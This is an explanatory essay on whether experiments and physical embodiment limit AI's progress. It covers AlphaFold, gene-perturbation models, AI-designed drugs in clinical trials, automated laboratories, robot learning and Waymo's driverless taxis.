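The best example of AI helping to find drugs that fit a protein is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A protein is a folded chain of amino acids, and its shape largely determines which drugs can bind to it. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In a 2020 contest that used proteins whose newly measured shapes weren't yet public, many of AlphaFold's predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements.

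AlphaFold replaced a great deal of laboratory work with computation, but it relied on earlier experiments, so it supports thinkism less than it appears to. It learned from about 170,000 measured structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven. Repeating those measurements would cost about $17 billion, at the common estimate of $100,000 per structure.

AlphaFold also needed the sequences of related proteins from many species. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a compensating change in the other, so positions that vary together across species are probably close together. AlphaFold learned to use these clues, which came from genes that other people had sequenced.

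Kelly is right that AlphaFold couldn't have worked without decades of experiments. But DeepMind didn't have to repeat those experiments for each new protein. It has published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, over a thousand times as many as people had measured. A lack of data can hold a field back for decades, then suddenly stop mattering once there are enough examples to learn from.

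### Predicting what a change to a gene will do

Researchers are now trying to do something similar for locks. They can turn a gene up or down in a living cell and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which makes about 200 million possible pairs, so nobody can test them all. A model that predicted the untested results would save many experiments.

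Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven neural networks with deliberately crude methods. In one test they used data from cells in which experimenters had boosted 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes. The networks trained on the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other pairs. The crude method added up the two genes' separate effects:

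predicted activity = activity with A boosted + activity with B boosted − normal activity

This method used no data on pairs of genes, yet all seven networks made substantially larger errors. Adding effects can't predict surprises, such as two genes that together do far more than the sum of their separate effects, but none of the networks was better at finding them than a method that always predicts no change.

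In another test, the networks had to predict the effect of changing a single gene that was missing from their training data. None consistently beat a method that always predicted the average of the results in the training data. The best predictions came from a simple linear model that used data from gene-changing experiments in a different type of cell. Pretraining on the gene activity of millions of ordinary cells helped only a little. One would expect this from Pearl's distinction between association and intervention, because a record of what cells normally do contains little information about what happens when someone interferes with them.

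Some researchers dispute the negative results. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, a preprint from October 2025, attributes those results to the scoring methods rather than the models. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, cites several studies on each side and concludes that "the jury is still out".

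Bad scoring can also make a network look much better than it is. In *The Delta Gap*, Gao (2026) examined the usual score, the correlation between the predicted and actual activity of all the genes. Changing one gene typically affects only tens or hundreds of the thousands that researchers measure. Suppose four genes have activity levels of 1, 4, 7 and 10, and an experiment raises the third to 8. A prediction that nothing will change has a correlation of 0.99 with the result, even though it misses the change in the third gene.

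GEARS, one of the best-known networks, got 0.977 on this score for 509 genes whose effects it hadn't seen. When Gao compared only the predicted and actual *changes*, the correlation fell to 0.076, while predicting the average change every time got 0.267. GEARS had mostly learned what undisturbed cells look like. The orbit network also had a nearly perfect score without learning the underlying law, but it did predict where the planets would go.

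Training the network to get the changes right raised its correlation to 0.179, and further corrections raised it to about 0.22, still below the average-change method's. The retrained network correctly predicted whether a gene's activity would rise or fall 68 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for that method. Gao also reports that the network transferred well from leukaemia cells to a dataset of lung cells. However, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues describe that dataset as coming from the leukaemia cells, so it may not test transfer between cell types.

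*VCBench* (2026) also tested nine models and found that simple reference methods were still among the best at predicting the effect of altering a pair of genes when neither gene had been in the training data. The models did better when they had trained on more of the genes involved. For now, these networks can't replace experiments, and the most promising way to improve them is to train them on more experiments. AlphaFold's history suggests that this could eventually work, but the folding problem stayed the same while researchers collected examples, whereas the effect of a gene depends on the type of cell, its surroundings and the activity of other genes.

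### Drugs in human trials

By mid-November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not given full approval to any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The title of an article published that September, *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), fairly summarizes the situation.

The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. Its owner, Takeda, says about 70 percent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, and expects the FDA's decision in early 2027. Whether it counts as an AI drug is debatable. Its designers combined machine learning with software from the company Schrödinger that simulates the physics of molecules. Schrödinger's chief executive says people didn't hear about this technology "because we weren't calling it AI". Zasocitinib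 acts on a protein that an existing psoriasis drug targets, so it is evidence that computers can help design a better drug for a known target.

Rentosertib is a better test because AI also helped choose the protein the drug targets. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Software from Insilico Medicine identified a protein called TNIK, which nobody had linked to fibrosis, and helped design a molecule to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that going from the target to a molecule ready for safety studies took about 18 months. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives the usual time as three to five years. Saving 1.5 to 3.5 years in a 12-year programme makes it 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast overall, about what the bottleneck formula predicts.

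*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 71 patients took one of three doses of the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety. Depending on the dose, 72 to 83 percent of patients on the drug had at least one adverse event, compared with 71 percent on the placebo. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

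Attention focused on lung capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, which rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 in those on the placebo. The ranges around these averages are wide, 11 to 186 and −116 to 76. Combining them gives a difference of about 119 millilitres, with a plausible range of roughly −11 to 248, which just includes no effect. Insilico also reports that higher doses tended to work better, which makes chance a less likely explanation. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* notes that the results for quality of life were largely inconclusive.

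A trial that could settle the matter began in September 2026. It will follow each of 320 patients for a year at 47 sites in China. City News Service reports that it should run until the end of 2029. Insilico Medicine (2026) quotes the lead investigator's estimate that approval will take three to four years "under favorable conditions". This last stage alone will take at least twice as long as finding the target and designing the molecule.

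Nobody can yet tell whether AI-designed drugs succeed more often. The FDA's figures, as AIAIAI.FYI gives them, show where drugs usually fail:

| Stage | Main question | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | About 70% |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work? | About 33% |
| Phase 3 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 25–30% |

A 2024 analysis found that 80 to 90 percent of drugs from AI companies passed phase 1 trials but only about 40 percent passed phase 2, and described the phase 2 rate as no better than usual. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a phase 2 rate of 45 percent for such companies and 29 percent for the whole industry. The two sources give similar phase 2 rates for AI companies and differ mainly in the rate they compare them with. Both AI company rates are based on few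 drugs. Ren Feng, co-chief executive of the AI drug company Insilico, told City News Service that AI drugs have yet to show a higher success rate because too few have finished the late stages.

The pattern in the 2024 analysis is what one would expect if AI designs better molecules but doesn't choose better biological targets. A well-designed molecule is more likely to be safe, and phase 1 trials mainly test safety. If the phase 1 success rate rose from 70 to 85 percent and nothing else changed, approvals would increase by only about a fifth.

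Investors seem to expect much more. Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spin-off, raised $5 billion in November 2026 at a reported valuation of $50 billion, according to Hindustan Times. The company hasn't yet tested a drug in people. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has encouraged hopes that AI will solve other intractable problems, the same article says, but that proof could be checked without experiments.

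### Laboratories where the model chooses the experiment

The bottleneck formula treats the time for experiments as fixed, but that time depends on how well the experiments are chosen. Suppose that one of 1,024 compounds kills a bacterium and that each test takes a week. Testing the compounds one by one could take almost 20 years. A chemist who can mix them could instead test half of them together, keep whichever half contains the active one, and repeat, which would find it in ten weeks. A laboratory with enough equipment could also test all 1,024 separately at the same time and finish in one week. Real compounds can interfere with one another when mixed, so the reduction is rarely this large, but good choices can still eliminate a lot of waiting.

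Machines have been making some of these choices for years. In 2009 Ross King and colleagues described Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about which yeast genes produce certain enzymes, then grew yeast to test them. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse described Robin, a group of AI agents that read the literature on a common cause of blindness, suggested drugs to try and analysed the results. People did the laboratory work. Robin used the first results to design a follow-up experiment, and eventually proposed ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug. The drug helped eye cells in a dish clear away debris, but that is far from showing that it can save a patient's sight.

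In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. Over six rounds, the model designed about 36,000 versions of a chemical mixture for making a protein and used the results of each round to plan the next. It lowered the cost of producing the protein by 40 percent. A model that works like this collects data as well as thinking about what Kelly called potential data.

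Automation can also produce convincing but mistaken results. In 2023 a robotic laboratory in Berkeley called the A-Lab reported making 41 new materials in 17 days. Other chemists, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, re-examined the measurements and concluded that it had made no new materials. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than the software allowed for. The A-Lab's experiments were real, but its software classified the results as discoveries on too little evidence.

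These laboratories are consistent with Kelly's claim that AI would have to be "embodied in the world" to get results, but they weaken the argument that biology won't progress rapidly because AI can only think. Amodei's forecast was about AI that designs and directs experiments. The systems so far have worked on reactions and cells that give results within hours or days, with equipment designed for automation, and none of them can shorten a trial that has to follow each patient for a year.

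### AI research as an experimental science

Kelly extends his argument to runaway AI self-improvement, saying that even a very smart machine would need experiments, data, and trial and error to invent a smarter one. He is right that thinking isn't enough, because researchers often can't tell whether a new training method works until they try it.

These experiments run on computers, however, so nobody has to wait for cells to divide, and more chips or a better program can speed up an experiment. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* suggests that progress has recently sped up. In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict unseen text, in this case the company's own code. METR calculated that the models' average penalty for wrong predictions had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

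According to standard scaling laws, which relate this penalty to the amount of data and computing, progress should have slowed. Better methods are therefore probably part of the explanation, although the record doesn't show how much AI contributed to them. A lower penalty on code doesn't translate directly into more useful models.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a similar point about methods in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in AI's abilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had usually estimated. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a training run that takes six weeks this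 year would take about one week next year on the same chips.

Shorter experiments change the result of the bottleneck formula. Suppose AI researchers spend half their time thinking and half waiting for training runs. Instant thinking would only double their speed, but if better algorithms also made the runs six times shorter, the work would go 12 times faster. In medicine, algorithms can't shorten a trial this way, because they can't speed up the scarring in a patient's lungs.

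Experiments still limit AI research, though. Kaplan also wrote that computing power remains "perhaps the most important resource" for this research, and developers tend to use more efficient algorithms to train larger models instead of finishing sooner. Researchers save time by trying ideas on small models first, but a method that works on a small model sometimes fails on a large one. A small model is a kind of simulation and, as Kelly would expect, it leaves something out. Researchers need a full-sized run to find out whether the omission mattered. That run takes weeks or months, compared with years for a drug trial.

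## Robots and the role of a body

Kelly wrote that AI has to be "embodied in the world" to be useful, by which he mostly meant that it has to run experiments and build prototypes. In the same essay he says that people think with their whole bodies, and that the nerves of the gut guide decisions people regard as rational. The first claim is about what a mind needs to get things done, and the second is about what it needs to think. A mind without a body might reason well but be unable to do a physical task such as unblocking a sink, and a machine might do the task without thinking.

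Kelly expects a mind with a very different body to think differently from people, and he counts that as an advantage. Other writers have made the stronger claim that a system without any contact with the world can't really understand anything.

### Elephants, toddlers and an octopus

Until the 1980s most AI researchers tried to build intelligence out of symbols and rules for manipulating them. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist then at MIT, attacked this approach in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). He argued that symbols mean nothing to a machine unless its own sensing and acting connect them to the world. He thought elephants were plainly intelligent, although they can't play chess. According to How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots*, he was a leading figure in a movement inspired by insects and other small animals instead of abstract problems. In *Building Brains for Bodies*, Brooks and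 Stein (1993) proposed a robot with vision, hearing and hands that would learn to "think" from bodily experience, working up to more and more abstract tasks.

Another roboticist, Hans Moravec, had noticed in the 1980s that computers could play draughts or take intelligence tests at an adult level but couldn't match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. He put this down to evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills are highly refined and feel effortless. Abstract reasoning is so recent that people still find it hard.

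The difference may also come from the data. People write down their mathematics, but nobody writes down what their muscles do. Face recognition helps to separate the two explanations, because it is an ancient skill for which photographs supply plenty of data. Machines now do it very well, which favours the explanation based on data. (Evolution may still explain part of the pattern, since models make most of their mistakes on easy questions when they have to look at a picture.)

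In 2020, Bender and her fellow linguist Alexander Koller made the best-known argument about meaning. They imagined two people on separate desert islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. Its replies are convincing as small talk. But when a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller conclude that a system can't learn meaning from form alone.

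### What models know about touch

The octopus story has become a poor guide to what language models can do in practice. A current chatbot gives sensible advice about bears because its training text contains a great deal about them, whereas the octopus had only two people's conversation to learn from. Bender and Koller could reply that the advice still means nothing to the model. They may be right, but then their argument no longer predicts which questions a model will fail to answer.

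The idea that abstract thought has to grow out of bodily experience has held up even worse. Claude worked out much of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an OpenAI model proved the value of the exponent of matrix multiplication, without first having to learn physical tasks such as stacking blocks. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks concedes much of this. He writes that everyone had expected language to need grounding in experience of the real world, but language models did without it. He says most researchers, himself included, found this head-spinning.

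A body could still matter for concepts that concern the body. In 2025 the psychologist Qihui Xu and colleagues compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with those of several language models. Some ratings did not directly concern the senses, such as how pleasant a thing is. Others measured how strongly people experience the thing through touch, smell or another sense, and others how much they use their hands, mouth or feet when dealing with it. The models agreed closely with people on the non-sensory ratings, less closely on the sensory ones, and least on those about movement.

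Models that had also trained on images came closer to people on ratings related to vision. The study's preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), suggests that access to only some of the senses could be enough for human-like concepts, but that each added sense may not bring an equal gain. The evidence for the effect of images is fairly weak, because GPT-4 differed from its text-only predecessor in many ways besides training on images.

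These results look more like missing information than missing understanding. Someone born blind would probably also make some mistakes when rating how strongly people experience a word through sight, and nobody would conclude that they don't understand English. The pattern also matches the amount of evidence in text, since writers constantly say whether things are pleasant but seldom mention which muscles they use to open a jar. Text does contain more about the senses than one might expect. Researchers have recovered part of the structure of human colour perception from models trained on text alone.

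*The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated, with 21 models, two experiments in which people had listed the properties of abstract concepts. People tend to draw on bodily sensations, feelings and social situations, and the models' lists differed from theirs in a large and consistent way. But the researchers also found signals inside Google's Gemma models that corresponded to these kinds of properties. So the models had at least some of the information but didn't use it as people do when they wrote their lists.

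None of these tests requires a model to handle physical objects. Kelly's other claim is relevant here, because knowing that people open jars with a twist of the wrist is very different from being able to open one. An AI can sometimes get physical work done by telling people what to do, as Robin did when people carried out its laboratory work, but that would defeat the purpose of automating housework.

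### From an instruction to a movement

Developers usually connect a language model to a robot by building a *vision-language-action model*. They start with a model that has already learned from text and images on the web, so it can match the word "sponge" with a picture of one. They then train it on recordings of people operating robots. Each moment of a recording includes the camera images, the instruction ("put the sponge in the sink") and the movement the operator made next. The model learns to predict the movement from the images and the instruction.

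Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, controlled a robot arm with ordinary tokens. It described each movement with seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. It divided each number's range into 256 bins, much as Vafa and colleagues did with the planets' coordinates. If the hand could move up to 5 centimetres either way in one step, each bin would be about 0.4 millimetres wide. The model picks a bin for each number, the arm moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats. Many later models skip the bins and produce a short burst of continuous movement.

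In Google's own tests, RT-2 succeeded 62 percent of the time in situations that the robot data didn't cover, compared with 32 percent for its predecessor, which hadn't had the same training on web data. Knowledge from text and pictures therefore helps a robot with tasks such as recognizing which object on the table is the dinosaur, but it helps much less with judging how hard to grip.

Errors can also accumulate in robots that learn this way, as they did in the simulations that sent planets into the sun. When a robot's hand is slightly off course, the robot receives a slightly unfamiliar image and makes a worse movement, and the hand can end up in a position that no operator ever recorded. Developers deal with this partly by recording people as they correct the robot's mistakes.

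Training robots takes far more data than developers have. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens of text, which would take one person more than 80,000 years to read without a break. The start-up Physical Intelligence had about 10,000 hours of robot recordings, or 14 months, when it described its model π0 in 2024. A year later, another start-up, Generalist AI, reported 270,000 hours, or about 31 years. Text is much more plentiful because people write it for their own reasons, whereas almost nobody operates a robot arm unless someone is paying for the recording. Recordings from one kind of robot are also only partly useful for another.

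### A match and a numb fingertip

Some companies hope to avoid the shortage by using video of people. Brooks cites the humanoid robot maker Figure, which argues that a humanoid can learn directly from everyday footage because it sees and moves much as a person does. He also cites a report that Tesla workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while folding T-shirts and picking up objects.

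Brooks thinks robots can't learn dexterity from video, because video leaves out touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip, and the muscles and tendons also register stretch and force. He describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly, gives up on a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long.

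He supports this with a more general argument about machine learning. Engineers building speech recognition, image labelling and language models first put the data into a form that earlier technology had shown to be sufficient, so these systems learn less from raw data than they seem to. Telephone companies, for instance, had already worked out how much of a voice signal they could discard before listeners stopped understanding it. No comparable technology exists for recording, transmitting and replaying touch, so nobody knows which parts of the signal a robot needs.

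The argument about recording is hard to answer, because no learning method can recover a signal that nobody measured and that leaves no visible trace. The argument about prepared data has weakened. Brooks's example for images is the convolutional network, which has some of the structure of an animal's visual system built in, but networks without that structure have matched convolutional networks given enough data.

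The match experiment also supports a smaller conclusion than the one Brooks draws. The woman did light the match, though numb fingertips made her slow. She was much better off than a robot, because she still had feeling in the rest of her hand and a lifetime of practice. Surgeons who operated through the da Vinci robot are a better counterexample. For about two decades, they felt almost nothing of the tissue they were cutting and sewing, and they learned to judge force by watching the tissue stretch. Sight can therefore replace a good deal of touch, at least for a skilled person.

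Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson gives a more useful account of which tasks suit robots that learn from demonstrations. He estimates that these robots are precise to within 1 to 3 centimetres. He explains that they can fold towels well because the task needs little force and the robot can see whether it has a grip. Hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out, or cleaning peanut butter off its own hand, would be much harder for the robot.

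Some builders have since added touch sensors to their robots. In October 2025, a few weeks after Brooks's essay, Figure announced a new robot with pressure sensors in its fingertips and a camera in each palm. The change suggests that Brooks was partly right, but also that the lack of touch is an engineering problem companies can work on. Brooks mentions a device from MIT that attaches a robot hand with touch sensors to a person's glove, so that researchers can record touch data from the robot hand while the person directs it. He still expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. His company sells wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investors' money, though he discloses this and his argument doesn't depend on it.

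### Robots in places they haven't seen

Company videos are poor evidence of a robot's dexterity, because viewers don't see the failed attempts. An independent test from 2025 gives a better idea. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran a version of the robot control model π0 in their own laboratory, where it hadn't been trained, and gave it about 300 trials of simple tasks with everyday objects. On average, it got about 42 percent of the way through a task. It often picked out the right object in a cluttered scene, but it sometimes froze halfway for no obvious reason.

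The other test was a Stanford-led competition with 50 household chores in a detailed simulation. The organisers supplied 10,000 demonstrations, and the winning entry scored 26 percent, with partial credit for unfinished chores. The chores took many steps, but a simulated kitchen is in some ways easier than a real one because nothing in it wears out or gets sticky.

Both results are at least a year old, and software agents improved from 2.5 to 41 percent on freelance projects in about that time, so the results are a weak guide to the newest robots. A test by Physical Intelligence gives some reason to expect improvement. The company trained its next model, π0.5, on recordings from different numbers of homes and tested it in new ones. Performance rose with the number of homes, and after about 100 it was close to that of a model trained in the test homes themselves. The company ran this test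 itself and covered only tidying and similar chores. But if the result holds more widely, robots struggle in unfamiliar kitchens mainly because they have been trained on too few kitchens.

### Taxis without drivers

Among physical tasks, this idea has been tried longest in driving. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began as a Google project in 2009 and opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Its cars use cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distances with laser light) and detailed maps of the streets they serve. Waymo was operating in 15 American cities by October 2026, according to Hong's *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026), and gave 15 million rides in 2025. In May 2026 it was providing 500,000 trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026).

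Waymo publishes its crash rates next to estimates for human drivers in the same areas. These figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

The first row implies about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The low count could be partly due to luck, but even nine crashes would have been 84 percent fewer than 58. The mileage is too small for a useful comparison of deaths alone, since American drivers average only a little over one death per 100 million miles.

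An independent study of older data reached a similar conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, so the researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers, and its injury crash rate was 81 percent lower. The rate for all crashes was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The comparison may understate Waymo's advantage, because people fail to report about half of their crashes.

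Both sets of figures apply only to the places where the cars drive. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that these are all urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways.

### Floods, roadworks and people on call

Waymo's service has had most trouble on freeways. It stopped using them in May 2026 because of problems with construction zones. In June it recalled thousands of cars after some drove past ramp closure signs into roadworks, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. It returned to freeways at the end of July. In November, California's regulators ordered it off freeways after repeated incidents, and it suspended freeway driving everywhere, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026). Anderson (2026), in *Waymo Has Just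 Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S*, reports that the cars also had difficulty with emergency vehicles.

Lack of practice can't be the whole explanation. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, Waymo says its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. But at that rate, a mistake that happens once in a million encounters will happen about every 100 days, and each set of roadworks is laid out differently. A separate recall followed an incident in April, when an empty car detected what might be an impassable flood, slowed down and drove into it. Its sensors had picked up the danger, so the fault lay in how the software responded.

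The cars also depend on people. When a car's software is uncertain what to do, it can request help from a remote worker, who gives advice but doesn't steer. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 of these workers on duty at a time for 3,000 cars, according to its *advice not control the role of remote assistance*. About half of them are in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) reports 161,824 stops for remote help in California in the third quarter, or one every 206 miles. Every company told Senator Ed Markey that its cars would not follow dangerous advice, but his office points to a federal investigation of a Waymo incident that casts doubt on this.

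The rate of remote help was the same in the second and third quarters, so another 33 million miles didn't visibly reduce it. But collisions in California fell from 291 to 201, even though the cars drove 18 percent further.

Waymo's record shows that software can handle a physical task in a messy public place. It is weaker evidence that home robots will follow soon, because driving is unusually well suited to machine learning. A well-driven car touches only the road, so the sense of touch, which Brooks considers essential for hands, hardly matters. A driver controls the car with little more than a steering wheel and two pedals, and a computer can record all three exactly while an ordinary person drives. A human hand has more than 20 joints, and no instrument records everything it feels. Waymo can also map a city's streets, but it would be impractical to map the inside of every home.

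The taxis also collect data while they earn money. In February, Waymo's fleet was driving over four million miles a week. At an average of 20 miles an hour, that is 200,000 hours a week, so the fleet would match Generalist AI's 270,000 hours of recordings in less than ten days. Development took 11 years before the public service began, and the work is still expensive. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several smaller businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million.

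A household robot's body is an obstacle, but it is also the only source of the data needed to overcome that obstacle. The robot won't become very useful until many of them are working in real homes, but nobody will buy one until it is useful. When 1X began taking orders for its home robot NEO in October 2025, its solution resembled Waymo's use of remote workers, but gave the workers more control. If the robot can't do a chore, the customer can let a company employee operate it remotely, and the recording becomes training data. The customer has to accept that a stranger will see inside the house through the robot's cameras.
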